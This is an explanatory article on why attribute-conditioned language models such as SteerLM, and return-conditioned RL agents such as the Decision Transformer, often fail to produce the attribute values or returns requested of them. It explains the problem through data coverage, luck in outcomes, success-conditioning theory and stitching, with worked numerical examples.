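# When models asked for an attribute value fail to produce it

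## How a model learns to take an attribute value as an instruction

Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning trains a language model so that users can later set properties of its output by number. Developers score every response in a training set for attributes such as helpfulness, humour or toxicity, then train the model to produce each response given the prompt and the scores. A user who wants a funnier answer asks for a higher humour score. Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 43-billion-parameter model this way in *SteerLM* (2023). Given the prompt "Tell me a joke", the model told one when humour was set to 9, the top of the scale, but replied that it didn't know any jokes when humour was set to 6 or lower.

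Dong and colleagues present this as useful for chatbots that have to stay formal, which seems fair at humour 0 but is harder to defend at 6. Someone who asks for 6 out of 9 presumably wants a mild joke, and the reply is also untrue, since the same model tells a joke at 9. On their other test prompt, about a good way to spend a day, low settings gave a plain list of activities, 6 added a cheeky reminder to brush your teeth, and 9 gave a cheesy line about spending the day with the user. A setting of 6 therefore produced light humour on one prompt and none on the other.

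Two prompts are too few to show when, in general, an output has the attribute value that the user requested. That depends on the model's training data.

### SteerLM's four steps

The better-known way to shape a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on human preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. This builds in one blend of preferences that users can't adjust afterwards. SteerLM was meant to give users that control through supervised training alone, which is simpler to run than RLHF.

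The first step is to train a scorer, which the SteerLM paper calls the attribute prediction model. The raw material is Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations in which people rated each response on 13 attributes. Dong and colleagues kept seven, rescaled each to a whole number from 0 to 9, and wrote the result as a line of text:

`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

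The scorer is itself a language model. It takes in a prompt and a response and learns to output this string.

In the second step, the scorer labels Open Assistant's own 48,800 conversations and another 348,600 from HH-RLHF, a dataset that came without attribute values. The scorer's predictions replace the human labels. Human raters misread instructions and some grade more harshly than others, and using a single scorer evens out these differences. The drawback is that "humour 6" now means whatever the scorer labels as 6.

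The third step is the attribute-conditioned fine-tuning. The developers take a fresh base model, show it the prompt, then the label string, then the response, and train it to predict the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss is

L = −E [ Σₜ log P(yₜ | v, x, y₍<t₎) ]

where x is the prompt, v the label string, yₜ the t-th token of the response and y₍<t₎ the tokens before it. E is the average over the training data. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the response that actually carried those labels. Bad responses stay in the data, with low scores attached, so the model also learns what low quality looks like. But at no point in this step does anyone sample a response from the model and check whether it has the values in the label string.

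In the fourth step, Dong and colleagues list every combination of attribute values that occurs in the labelled data, keep those with a quality value of 9, and draw from them at random. They attach the drawn combinations to training prompts, sample several responses to each prompt, and have the scorer rate them. Then they fine-tune the model a second time.

This second round labels each response with the *achieved* value, the value the scorer gave it, and discards the *requested* value. If the model was asked for humour 6 and produced a flat refusal that scored 0, the refusal enters training as a correct example of humour 0. The model gets more data, but nothing directly penalises it for missing the requested value.

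NVIDIA's later papers revised the method. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) moved to a 0–4 scale, added attributes such as verbosity and correctness, and dropped the fourth step because it brought minimal gains. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the original method does not explicitly make responses follow the requested values, and proposes a version that tries to.

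### The same idea in agents

Researchers who train agents to play games or control robots had used the same trick for some years. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, collects rewards, and normally learns to predict which actions will bring more. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed instead giving the agent the desired reward as an input, in a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time".

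The training examples are made in hindsight. If an agent once happened to earn 12 points over 50 steps, that stretch becomes an example of how to obey the command "get 12 points in 50 steps", even though nobody gave the command at the time. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm. When there are few enough situations to count, the algorithm learns what fraction of the past stretches that started in a given situation, lasted a given number of steps and earned a given number of points began with each action.

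*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to fixed datasets and to the transformer, the type of network behind GPT. Its model takes in a running sequence of the return still to come (the return is the total reward in an episode), the situation and the action, and learns to predict the next action. To use the model, someone enters a desired return, and the program subtracts each reward from that number as the reward arrives.

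This family of methods is called return-conditioned supervised learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the Decision Transformer as closer to conditional behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded actions with the return as an extra input. It adds that such a model is limited by what its dataset covers.

This closely matches SteerLM. The prompt corresponds to the situation, the response to the action, and the attribute value to the return. Whoever wrote the training responses corresponds to the *behaviour policy*, which is whatever chose the actions in an agent's data. However, as Chen and colleagues point out, conditional text generation mostly assumes a constant label, whereas an agent's requested return shrinks as it collects reward. An agent's return also comes from the world and may involve luck, while a humour score comes from a scorer that rates the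 finished text.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of conditioning in language models from control codes based on a text's source, such as its subreddit, to labels that mark passages as good or bad. The paper's own model, from November 2026, conditions on a vocabulary of 844 features during pretraining, so this is still an active line of work.

### What conditioning computes

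Give such a model unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it perfectly. What will it do when somebody requests a value? Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the answer down for agents:

P(action | situation, value) = P(action | situation) × P(value | situation, action) ÷ P(value | situation)

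This is Bayes' rule. The first factor on the right is the behaviour policy, or how often the data contain this action in this situation. The second is how often this action came with the requested value. The divisor is how common the value was in this situation. The trained model therefore copies the behaviour policy after re-weighting it towards actions that tended to come with the requested value. Wang and colleagues derive the same relation for language models in *HelpSteer2*, where the probability of a response given the prompt and the attributes is proportional to its probability given the prompt alone, times the probability that the scorer gives it those attributes.

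For example, suppose the training data contain 100 replies to requests for a joke, 90 of them puns and 10 anecdotes. Most of the puns score below 6 for humour, while the anecdotes usually score 6.

| Kind of reply | Replies in the data | Replies that scored 6 | Chance that this kind scores 6 | Share of all the 6s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pun | 90 | 9 | 10% | 60% |
| Anecdote | 10 | 6 | 60% | 40% |

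A user now asks for humour 6. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.15 = 0.6 for puns, so the model tells a pun 60% of the time and an anecdote 40% of the time. If new puns and anecdotes score 6 as often as the old ones did, the output will score 6 with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30, compared with 0.60 if the model always told an anecdote.

Training worked correctly here. The model learned what accompanied a score of 6, which was mostly puns because the data were mostly puns, but the user wanted whatever would *cause* a 6. These differ whenever a common action occasionally gets the value and a rare action gets it reliably.

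The example lumps all puns together, but the problem disappears if the scorer always gives the same text the same score and the model can tell exactly which puns score 6. P(value | situation, action) is then either 1 or 0 for each text, so the formula filters out every text that doesn't score 6. SteerLM's scorer is consistent in this way because it always outputs its most probable label. A perfectly trained SteerLM should therefore produce the requested values on prompts that its data cover. When it misses, the more likely causes are a network that can't tell the responses apart or data with few examples that fit the request.

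### Requests that the data lack

The divisor in the formula, P(value | situation), measures *coverage*, which is how often the requested value occurs in the data for that situation. When coverage is zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the ideal behaviour is undefined.

Srivastava and colleagues ran into this immediately, because with limited experience there is often no past stretch that matches the situation, the return and the length together. They trained a neural network to fill the gaps. They compare this to hitting a ball. After a few tries, an agent should be able to work out that a harder hit sends the ball faster, even if it has never hit that hard. Extrapolating like this is often reasonable, but the training objective doesn't constrain what the agent does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about asking for a return far above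 anything in the data, which it calls an "extrapolation request".

A request can fall outside the data in three ways.

**The requested value is beyond the range in the data.** For example, a user might ask for 150 points when nobody in the data scored above 100. Such requests are routine with agents. Schmidhuber suggested requesting twice the highest reward achieved so far, and according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), people who run Decision Transformers generally start with a value above the theoretical maximum to prompt better play. A 0–9 label string leaves less room for out-of-range requests, but the data may not use the whole scale for every attribute. When Wang and colleagues converted Open Assistant's humour ratings to a 0–4 scale for *HelpSteer*, the average was only 0.72.

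**The combination is new.** Each requested value is common in the training data, but the values never appear together. Seven attributes with ten values each allow ten million label strings, and SteerLM trained on about 400,000 conversations, so most strings can't have occurred. Which combinations are missing depends partly on how the attributes correlate. In the HelpSteer2 data, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so a novelist who wants a character to give a thorough, useful-sounding and factually wrong answer is asking for something those data barely contain.

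**The value is common in the training data, but not for this kind of prompt.** Humour 6 may appear often in small talk but never in replies to tax questions. This case is the easiest to overlook, since a count over the whole dataset will show many examples of the value. For this reason, Brandfonbrener and colleagues define coverage state by state, requiring the requested return to have some minimum probability in the state where the agent receives the request.

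The joke failure may well be an example of this. Actual jokes probably score near the top for humour. If so, the replies to joke requests that scored 6 or lower were mostly not jokes, and the model learned to produce non-jokes at those scores. This is a guess, because Dong and colleagues report neither the number of joke requests in their data nor the humour scores of the refusals. SteerLM's fourth step could help in principle, because it pairs label strings with prompts they hadn't appeared with before. It can't help with new combinations of values, because it only uses strings already in the data.

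Some unseen requests are also impossible to meet. An agent with one move left can't earn 50 points if no move is worth more than 10, and a one-word answer can't be verbose. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines, for each situation, the set of values that some action could attain, and calls a request feasible only if it lies in that set or arbitrarily close to it. We learn little about a model from a missed request unless the request was feasible, in which case the miss is a failure even if the data had no example of it.

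### What counts as success

People who say that a model "follows" a requested value can mean quite different things by it.

The weakest claim about a model's response to a requested value is that asking for a higher value gets a higher one. A correlation between requested and achieved values shows this, and the Decision Transformer had a high correlation on every task in the original paper. But the correlation can be high even when the model misses by a lot. A model that scores 4, 4.5 and 5 when asked for 3, 6 and 9 has a perfect correlation but never produces the requested value.

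A stricter standard requires the output to match the requested value. Pei and colleagues call this target alignment and measure the gap between the requested return and the chosen action's average return, since a single run can land high or low by luck. The right standard depends on the use. Someone who moves a slider until the text looks right only needs the text to change in the right direction, while a developer who sets toxicity to 0 and ships the product needs the output to match that setting.

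Neither standard covers what happens to attributes the user didn't mention. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures this by treating a text as a point in space, with one axis per attribute, each scaled from 0 to 1. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between the point the user wanted and the point the model reached. The paper splits this error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is how far the model overshot or undershot in the requested direction, as a fraction of the requested change. *Side effects* are the movement at right angles to the request, as a fraction of all the movement.

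For instance, a text starts at 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for length, and the user wants difficulty at 0.7 with length unchanged. The model returns a text at 0.5 for difficulty and 0.65 for length. The change in difficulty was 0.2 short of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. Length drifted by 0.15 and the text moved 0.25 overall, so the side-effect score is 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.6. An evaluation that measured only the direction of the change in reading difficulty would have counted this as a success.

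The SteerLM joke does badly on all of these. Raising the humour value from 0 to 6 didn't make the reply funnier, a refusal is far from a 6 on any sensible reading of the scale, and the user who wanted a mild joke lost helpfulness as well as humour.

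## What proofs show about outcomes that depend on luck

Even with unlimited training data and a perfect fit, a model can miss a requested value that it saw thousands of times, because some of the examples with that value got it by chance. The model copies what people or agents did in those examples, but it can't reproduce the chance events that helped them. Most of the proofs are about agents, where the requested value is a return. They also apply to text, once we work out where luck enters a written reply.

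### A request for 1 that loses money

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game that ends after one move. A safe move always gives a reward of 1. A small gamble gives 1 half the time, but averages −2.5 because of its losses. A big gamble averages −5. The training data come from a player who picks each move a third of the time.

Now someone requests a reward of 1. Suppose the data hold 600 games, 200 for each option. All 200 safe moves paid 1, and so did 100 of the small gambles, while no big gamble paid exactly 1. Of the 300 games with the requested reward, two-thirds were safe moves and one-third were small gambles. The model copies these proportions, so its average reward is

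2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The user asks for 1 but loses money on average, even though one move always pays 1. More data wouldn't help, because the true ratio of safe moves to small gambles among games that paid 1 is two to one, and a larger dataset would only estimate that ratio more precisely.

The model goes wrong because it copies 300 games in which the small gamble never loses, but the gamble can lose in the real environment. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could produce this set of games there.

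Requests for values at the top of the range can miss by much more. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 10, while another has a 1% chance of leading to 100. Only the second action ever produced 100, so a model asked for 100 always chooses it and gets an average reward of 1. The paper distinguishes randomness in the agent's choice of action, which conditioning can change, from randomness in the environment, which conditioning does not affect.

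### When a model can meet a request every time

Paster and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They call a goal *consistently achievable* if a model asked for it reaches it in every episode, so that the expected distance between the requested and the achieved value is zero. They assume that the goal occurs in the data, that the model has learned the exact conditional probabilities, and that it takes the whole history of the episode into account. The goal is then consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

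P(next situation | history) = P(next situation | history, the episode reached the goal)

Knowing that an episode reached the goal must not change the probabilities of the environment's random outcomes. The gambling game does not meet this condition, because the small gamble normally wins half the time but won every time among games that paid 1.

The condition is sufficient because the probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Conditioning on the goal gives the model the action probabilities from the successful episodes, while the environment's responses keep their ordinary probabilities. If those ordinary probabilities were the same in the successful episodes, the model reproduces these episodes in their original proportions and therefore reaches the goal every time.

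The "only if" half is slightly too strong. Suppose a chatbot greets a user, who then asks an easy question or a hard one with equal probability. In the training data, the easy question always got a good answer, the hard one got a good answer half the time, and only good answers earned a top rating. Two-thirds of the top-rated conversations therefore had the easy question, so the rating carries information about luck, and the theorem rules the goal out. But a model asked for a top rating would copy only the good answers to both questions and get the top rating every time. The proof of this half establishes the equality only for episodes that the trained model produces, not for the training data. Luck does no harm if a later choice can still secure the goal, as it can here but not in the gambling game.

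Paster and colleagues added the requirement about history after Yang and colleagues found a counterexample to an earlier draft of their paper, which made the same claim for models that see only the current situation. Language models normally meet this requirement because they condition on all the preceding text that fits in their context.

Another restriction, which matters more for text, is that Paster and colleagues treat the reward as a fixed function of the situation and the action, so luck affects only which situation comes next. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result that also allows random rewards. They require that the signal given to the model carry no information about any reward or next situation that isn't already in the history. Under this condition, the model's average return equals the average return of the training episodes that had this signal. This guarantee is weaker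 than reaching the goal in every episode, but it's usually the strongest one possible when rewards are random.

Both results suggest labelling each example with the return that its behaviour earns *on average* instead of the return it happened to get. In the gambling game, the safe move gets the label 1, the small gamble −2.5 and the big gamble −5, so a request for a return of 1 now selects only the safe move. According to *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025), Schmidhuber's original proposal, made at the start of the field, already switched from actual to expected returns for environments with randomness. Learning which outcomes were luck is the hard part, and Paster's and Yang's teams both built training methods for this and tested them on agents.

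### How much randomness a request can tolerate

Few environments are completely free of luck. Under three assumptions, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how much harm a small amount of luck can do.

The proofs rely on three assumptions. The first is return coverage, meaning that for every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the training episodes achieved the requested return. The second is near determinism, meaning that each action has a normal result, and the reward or next situation differs from it with probability at most ε. The third is that the requested return shrinks by each reward the agent collects, as in a Decision Transformer.

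If an episode lasts H steps and each step pays between 0 and 1, then

requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Because the bound divides by α, rare requests are much more exposed to luck. Suppose actions in a one-step task have an abnormal result 1% of the time. If half the training episodes achieved the requested return, flukes can account for only a few of them, and the bound on the shortfall is 0.04. If only 1% of the episodes achieved it, every one of them could have been a fluke. The bound is then 1.02, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the largest possible reward. The bound also loosens quickly as tasks get longer, since there are more steps at which something can go wrong and more reward to lose when it does.

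Without randomness, ε is zero and the shortfall disappears, regardless of the task's length. An agent asked for the best attainable return then behaves optimally, as long as the data contain that return for each starting situation.

When outcomes are partly random, a user can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for less. Suppose one action always yields 0.9, while another yields 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A request for 1 selects the second action, which yields only 0.1 on average, so the user would do better to request 0.9 and get the first. But the user has to know to ask for 0.9, and the model doesn't indicate this.

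In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, no request works. Both actions pay either 1 or 0, and the behaviour policy rarely picks the good one. With ε set to 0.1, a hundred training episodes look like this:

| Action | Times chosen | Times it paid 1 | Times it paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Bad action | 90 | 9 | 81 |

Each action accounts for nine of the eighteen wins, so a model asked for 1 picks each of them half the time and averages 0.5. A model asked for 0 picks the bad action almost always and averages about 0.11. The data contain no other values. The table shows that always taking the good action would average 0.9, but neither request gets the model to do that.

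Making the actions more predictable doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the good action won 99% of the time and the bad action 1% of the time, but the behaviour policy chose the good one in only 1% of episodes. The wins would still split evenly between the two actions, because the good action's rarity in the data would exactly offset its reliability, and the model would still average 0.5.

### Why conditioning still improves on the data

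The model in this last example does badly compared with the best policy, but it wins half the time, while the behaviour policy that produced its training data won only 18 times out of 100. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that this kind of improvement is not a coincidence.

Russo studies methods that sort episodes into successes and failures and train a model to imitate the successes. Requesting an attribute value fits this description if "success" means the output got exactly that value. By Bayes' rule, each action's new probability is its old probability times its success rate divided by the average success rate, so actions that succeed more often than average become more common. The overall success rate therefore never falls, and it stays the same only when the choice of action doesn't affect success.

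The gambling game is consistent with this. The original player got a reward of exactly 1 in half of all games, and the model gets it in five-sixths. The average reward also improves, from −2.17 to −0.17. Russo is right that making the request helped, even though it isn't reliably met, as Paster and colleagues point out.

Russo also proves that conditioning on success exactly solves a type of optimisation problem used in reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including the widely used PPO, use old data to estimate how much better each action is than the average. These estimates are accurate only near the old behaviour, so the algorithms keep the new policy within a limited distance of the old one, called a *trust region*. Conditioning on success gives the policy with the largest estimated improvement within a certain distance, measured by the chi-squared divergence,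 which averages the squared relative change in each action's probability.

Nobody has to set the size of the trust region, because the data fix it. It equals a quantity that Russo calls *action-influence*:

action-influence = (standard deviation of success rates across actions ÷ average success rate)²

Action-influence measures how much the choice of action matters. In every situation, it equals both the relative improvement from a single conditioned choice and the distance that the policy moves. In the two-action table above, the average success rate is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the action-influence is (0.24 ÷ 0.18)² ≈ 1.78. A 178% improvement raises the success rate from 0.18 to 0.5, as before. When an episode has several steps, the improvement is at least this large.

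The guaranteed improvement can be very small. In Russo's example, one arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and another with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy pulls each half the time. When conditioned on success, the model pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time. This raises its success rate from 0.5 to only 0.50005, while always pulling the better arm would give 0.505. The gain is small because the arms are so similar that a success is almost no evidence of which one produced it.

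Russo regards this failure as fairly benign because the developer can predict it. If the conditioned model's probabilities barely differ from the original model's, conditioning has gained little, and the developer can tell this without generating and rating new outputs. I think this is right for a developer who mainly wants to avoid making a model worse, but it's less comforting for a user who has moved a slider from 5 to 9 and sees no difference.

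Bayes' rule also limits how much conditioning on success can raise the probability of a rare action. No action succeeds more than 100% of the time, so its probability can be multiplied by at most 1 ÷ (average success rate). If half of all replies succeed, even an excellent kind of reply that appears once in 10,000 can at most double in frequency, to twice in 10,000.

Repeating the procedure helps if each round collects fresh data from the latest model. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under fairly mild conditions the rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already took, since an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Convergence can be slow when the best actions have similar success rates. If two arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, each round multiplies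 the odds of choosing the better arm by about 1.02, so a model that starts with even odds needs about 230 rounds to pull that arm 99% of the time.

Brun and Sun's result applies to a single, fixed definition of success. A model with sliders has to serve many requests, and Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that retraining can make such a model worse because it pools replies to different requests. Suppose style A scores 9 in 80% of cases and 6 otherwise, while style B scores 6 in 80% of cases and 9 otherwise. A good model uses A for every request for 9 and B for every request for 6, and it gets the requested score 80% of the time. Its developers collect equal numbers of replies to both requests, label them with the scores they achieved, and retrain. Half the pooled replies are in each style, and 20% of the 9s come from B. The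 new model therefore uses B for a fifth of the requests for 9, and it gets the requested score only 68% of the time.

This is consistent with Russo, because the retrained model is better than the pooled replies, which scored 9 only half the time. But it's worse than the model that produced them. This loss occurs only if the scores depend on luck. If A always scored 9 and B always scored 6, the labels would sort the pool perfectly and retraining would do no harm.

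### A higher bar helps, then favours volatile choices

Russo's guarantee covers the event the model is conditioned on, which may not be what the user cares about. In Yang and colleagues' example, asking for 100 makes 100 more likely but means giving up a sure 10.

Developers often define success as a return above some threshold, and Russo works out what happens as the threshold rises. His example has 100 arms with rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine are volatile, averaging 0.5 but with most rewards near 0 or 1. The remaining arm averages 0.9, and its rewards are rarely far from that. The behaviour policy pulls every arm equally often, so its average reward is 0.504.

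As a benchmark, Russo treats each reward as a probability of success, so a reward of 0.7 means a 70% chance and the success rate equals the average reward. The table compares this benchmark with two thresholds. To simplify the arithmetic, all the volatile arms in the table have the same distribution, taken from the middle of Russo's range.

| What counts as success | Success rate of the good arm | Success rate of a volatile arm | Good arm's share of pulls after conditioning | Average reward |
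|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1% | 0.504 |
| Benchmark | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 separates the arms more sharply than the benchmark does, because the good arm nearly always reaches it and the volatile arms mostly don't. The improvement is about 2.6 times as large as with the benchmark. At a threshold of 0.99, the model ends up worse than the data, because the good arm almost never reaches it and the volatile arms occasionally do.

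Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off. The improvement from a threshold, relative to the benchmark, is the square root of the ratio of the threshold's action-influence to the benchmark's, multiplied by the correlation between how good the actions look under the two definitions of success. Raising the threshold tends to increase its action-influence, which helps as long as the correlation is positive. Beyond some point the correlation turns negative, and greater action-influence then makes the result worse.

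The gains and losses in the table are both small. Even with the better threshold, 97% of pulls go to volatile arms, because the good arm started at 1% and one round of conditioning increases its share only slightly. The loss at 0.99 is small because nearly all the arms average 0.5. When the volatile option is much worse than the alternative, as in the choice between a sure 10 and a 1% chance of 100, an excessive request loses most of the reward.

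### What carries over to text

When a language model writes a response, the situation is the text so far and the action is choosing the next token. The result is always the same text with that token added, so chance plays no part in what follows from a choice. The model does pick tokens at random, but this randomness is in its own choices, which are what conditioning changes. Russo notes that imitating successful actions in general "cannot re-create the luck" behind them, but writing text involves no luck of this kind.

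If a scorer always gives the same response the same value, as SteerLM's does, exact conditioning gives zero probability to every response that lacks the requested value. This still holds when the model generates one token at a time. A token that leads only to responses with the wrong value also has zero probability, so every response the model produces has the requested value.

The theorems about agents lead to the same conclusion. When ε is zero, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the shortfall is zero, even for a response of a thousand tokens. Russo's formula also allows a large improvement in this case. Suppose a fifth of the responses to some prompt score 6 for humour, and treat each whole response as one action. The action-influence is then 4, so conditioning on a score of 6 raises the success rate by 400%, from 20% to 100%.

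This argument requires coverage for the prompt in question, and the scorer that made the labels must also judge the output. It also assumes perfect training, although Russo has a result for imperfectly trained models. For text, the success rate differs from the ideal by at most the square root of half the excess training loss, where the excess is summed over the whole response. An excess of 0.02 guarantees a success rate of at least 90%, but for a 500-token response this allows an average of only 0.00004 per token, which is very demanding.

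Luck returns when the labels are individual human ratings. Two people can rate the same joke differently, and nothing in the text tells the model which of them will read it. Suppose the training data contain replies in two styles. Style A always gets a 7 for humour. Style B is divisive: a fifth of the time the rater loves it and gives it a 9, and otherwise it gets a 3. Its average is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2. A perfectly trained model responds to requests as follows:

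| Requested value | Style the model uses | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | 4.2 |
| 7 | A | 7 |
| 9 | B | 4.2 |

A user who raises the setting from 7 to 9 gets replies that most people find much less funny. The model responds to a request for 9 exactly as it does to a request for 3, because only style B ever received a 3 or a 9. So the model fails to meet even the weakest standard of success, that a higher request should get a higher value, even though nothing went wrong in training.

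Russo's guarantee still holds. If the data contain equal numbers of both styles, 10% of the replies got a 9, and the model asked for a 9 gets one 20% of the time, but the average rating falls from 5.6 to 4.2. Yang and colleagues' condition explains the drop. Once you know the text of a style B reply, learning that it got a 9 tells you something about the rater but nothing more about the reply.

Real ratings would rarely be this clear-cut. If style A also got a 9 one time in twenty, and the data were still evenly split, a fifth of the replies to a request for 9 would be in style A and the average rating would rise to about 4.8. If style A made up 90% of the data, the average would be about 6.2. The danger is greatest when people disagree about the attribute, as they do about humour or creativity, and when divisive replies are common. It doesn't arise for attributes like length, which a program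 can count.

Training the model on a scorer's labels instead of the raters' raw ratings removes most of this problem. A scorer that predicts the average rating labels the two styles 7 and 4.2. SteerLM's scorer, which outputs the most probable label, would ideally label them 7 and 3. In both cases no reply is labeled 9, so asking for a 9 becomes an out-of-distribution request instead of a request for style B, which only sometimes earns a 9. The fix depends on the scorer's accuracy, and a scorer can make systematic mistakes of its own.

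The remaining source of luck is other speakers. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with randomness, because an agent can't control what the other person says. This matters when a label describes a whole conversation. For example, a support chatbot might be trained on conversations labelled with the customer's final rating. Asking a question before suggesting a fix reliably earns an 8. Guessing the fault straight away earns a 9 when the guess is right and a 2 when it's wrong, so a chatbot asked for a 9 will guess.

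Labelling each reply separately avoids this, as long as the score depends only on the reply and what came before it, because the customer's words are by then a fixed part of the prompt. Even with one label for the whole conversation, an unexpected answer from the customer does no harm if the chatbot can still get a 9 afterwards, but a wrong guess that has already annoyed the customer is harder to undo.

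## What proofs show about values missing from the training data

The ideal model's behaviour is undefined for an attribute value missing from the training data, but a real network still produces output when a user requests that value.

### Why the training loss leaves the response open

The loss in attribute-conditioned fine-tuning is the sum of the model's errors over the labelled responses in the training set. A label that never occurs there adds nothing to this sum, so two models can fit the data equally well, even perfectly, and still respond to the missing label in completely different ways.

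A language model starts by looking up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token it reads. Suppose developers give every humour level its own token, and no training example contains the token for 7. The loss is then the same whatever the vector for 7 is. A user who requests 7 could get the humour of a 9 if the vector equals the one for 9, or a completely serious reply if it equals the one for 0.

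SteerLM is in a better position because it writes attribute values as ordinary digits. The digit 7 appeared many times in its base model's training data, and it can also appear in the fine-tuning data for other attributes, as in "quality:7". The model may well have learned that 7 lies between 6 and 8. But if the fine-tuning data has no examples with humour 7, fine-tuning doesn't test whether the model applies this to humour.

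Developers can also feed the value in as a quantity, which builds in the order of the numbers, but the training data still don't determine how the model treats values outside their range. Suppose the data contain length settings from 0 to 5, and replies have 20 words per point. One model might continue the line and answer a request for 9 with 180 words. Another might stop at 100 words, which fits the same examples equally well. The developers' choice of network affects the answer, because networks built from ReLU units, a common type, eventually continue in a straight line, while networks built from saturating units eventually level off.

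Agents usually receive the requested return as a number, but they don't necessarily learn how different values relate. Ding, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models*, found that such models tend to treat each return as an unrelated task, so what they learn from low-return episodes doesn't carry over to high-return requests.

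### Rare values need much more data

A value that occurs rarely causes a milder version of the same problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how far a model trained on limited data can fall short of the ideal conditioned model:

ideal model's average return − trained model's average return ≤ (C/α) × H² × √(2L)

α is the coverage and H is the number of steps, as in the bound on luck, but the coverage must now hold in every situation, not only at the start. L measures how far the trained model's action probabilities are from the ideal ones, averaged over the training data. C is an upper limit on how much more often the ideal model enters any situation than the behaviour policy did.

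Coverage matters because L is an average over all the returns in the data. If only 1% of the examples have the requested return, the model's error on them can be 100 times the average. In a one-step task with C equal to 1 and L equal to 0.0002, the bound on the shortfall is 0.04 when coverage is 50%. It rises to 2 when coverage is 1%, which again guarantees nothing.

This shortfall doesn't depend on luck, so it can remain even when every action has a fixed result. More data helps slowly because the part of the bound that depends on the size of the dataset shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes. If coverage is halved, keeping the same guarantee takes 16 times as many episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the fourth root is the best possible rate, but they show with an example that poor coverage can be extremely harmful.

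In their example, an agent first chooses between two branches, and the behaviour policy chooses each half the time. In the good branch, one action gives a reward of 1 per step, but the behaviour policy continues with it only 10% of the time. In the bad branch, the rewarded action gives only 0.5, and the policy continues with it 50% of the time. Only the policy's choices are random.

An episode can earn 3 points from three steps in the good branch, with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or from six steps in the bad branch, with probability 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. Most episodes that earned 3 points therefore went through the bad branch, and a model asked for 3 points usually goes there too. It still earns the 3 points, but it can't earn more than about H/2 in the bad branch, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The model prefers the good branch only if the user requests more than H/2, and fewer than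 one episode in 10^(H/2) earns that much. With 20 steps, that is fewer than one episode in ten billion.

The individual steps are common, though. About one episode in twenty shows the good branch giving a reward of 1. Methods based on dynamic programming estimate the value of each step and combine the estimates, so they need examples only of the steps, while return-conditioned supervised learning needs a whole episode that went well.

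The same can happen with text if a score depends on every part of a reply. Suppose a reply scores 9 for humour only if all ten of its sentences are funny, and each sentence in the training data is funny 10% of the time, independently of the others. Funny sentences are easy to find, but only one reply in ten billion scores 9.

### Joining good parts of different episodes

In reinforcement learning, *stitching* means combining good parts of different episodes into an episode better than any in the data. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that return-conditioned models can fail to stitch even when nothing is random and the data include every action in every situation.

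The counterexample has two steps, and at each step going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. The data contain two episodes, left then right and right then left, each with a total return of 1. Going left twice would give a return of 2, so someone requests that return.

At the first step, the only return in the data is , and it appears equally often with left and right. The data don't determine how the model responds to a request for 2, so Zhou and colleagues assume that, given an unseen history, the model behaves like a weighted mixture of the training histories that end in the same situation. At the first step there is only one such history, and its requested return is 1, so the model treats the request for 2 as a request for 1. It therefore goes right half the time, after which it can't earn 2. Its average return is at most 1.5 and could be as low as 0.5, depending on how the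 mixture is weighted at the second step.

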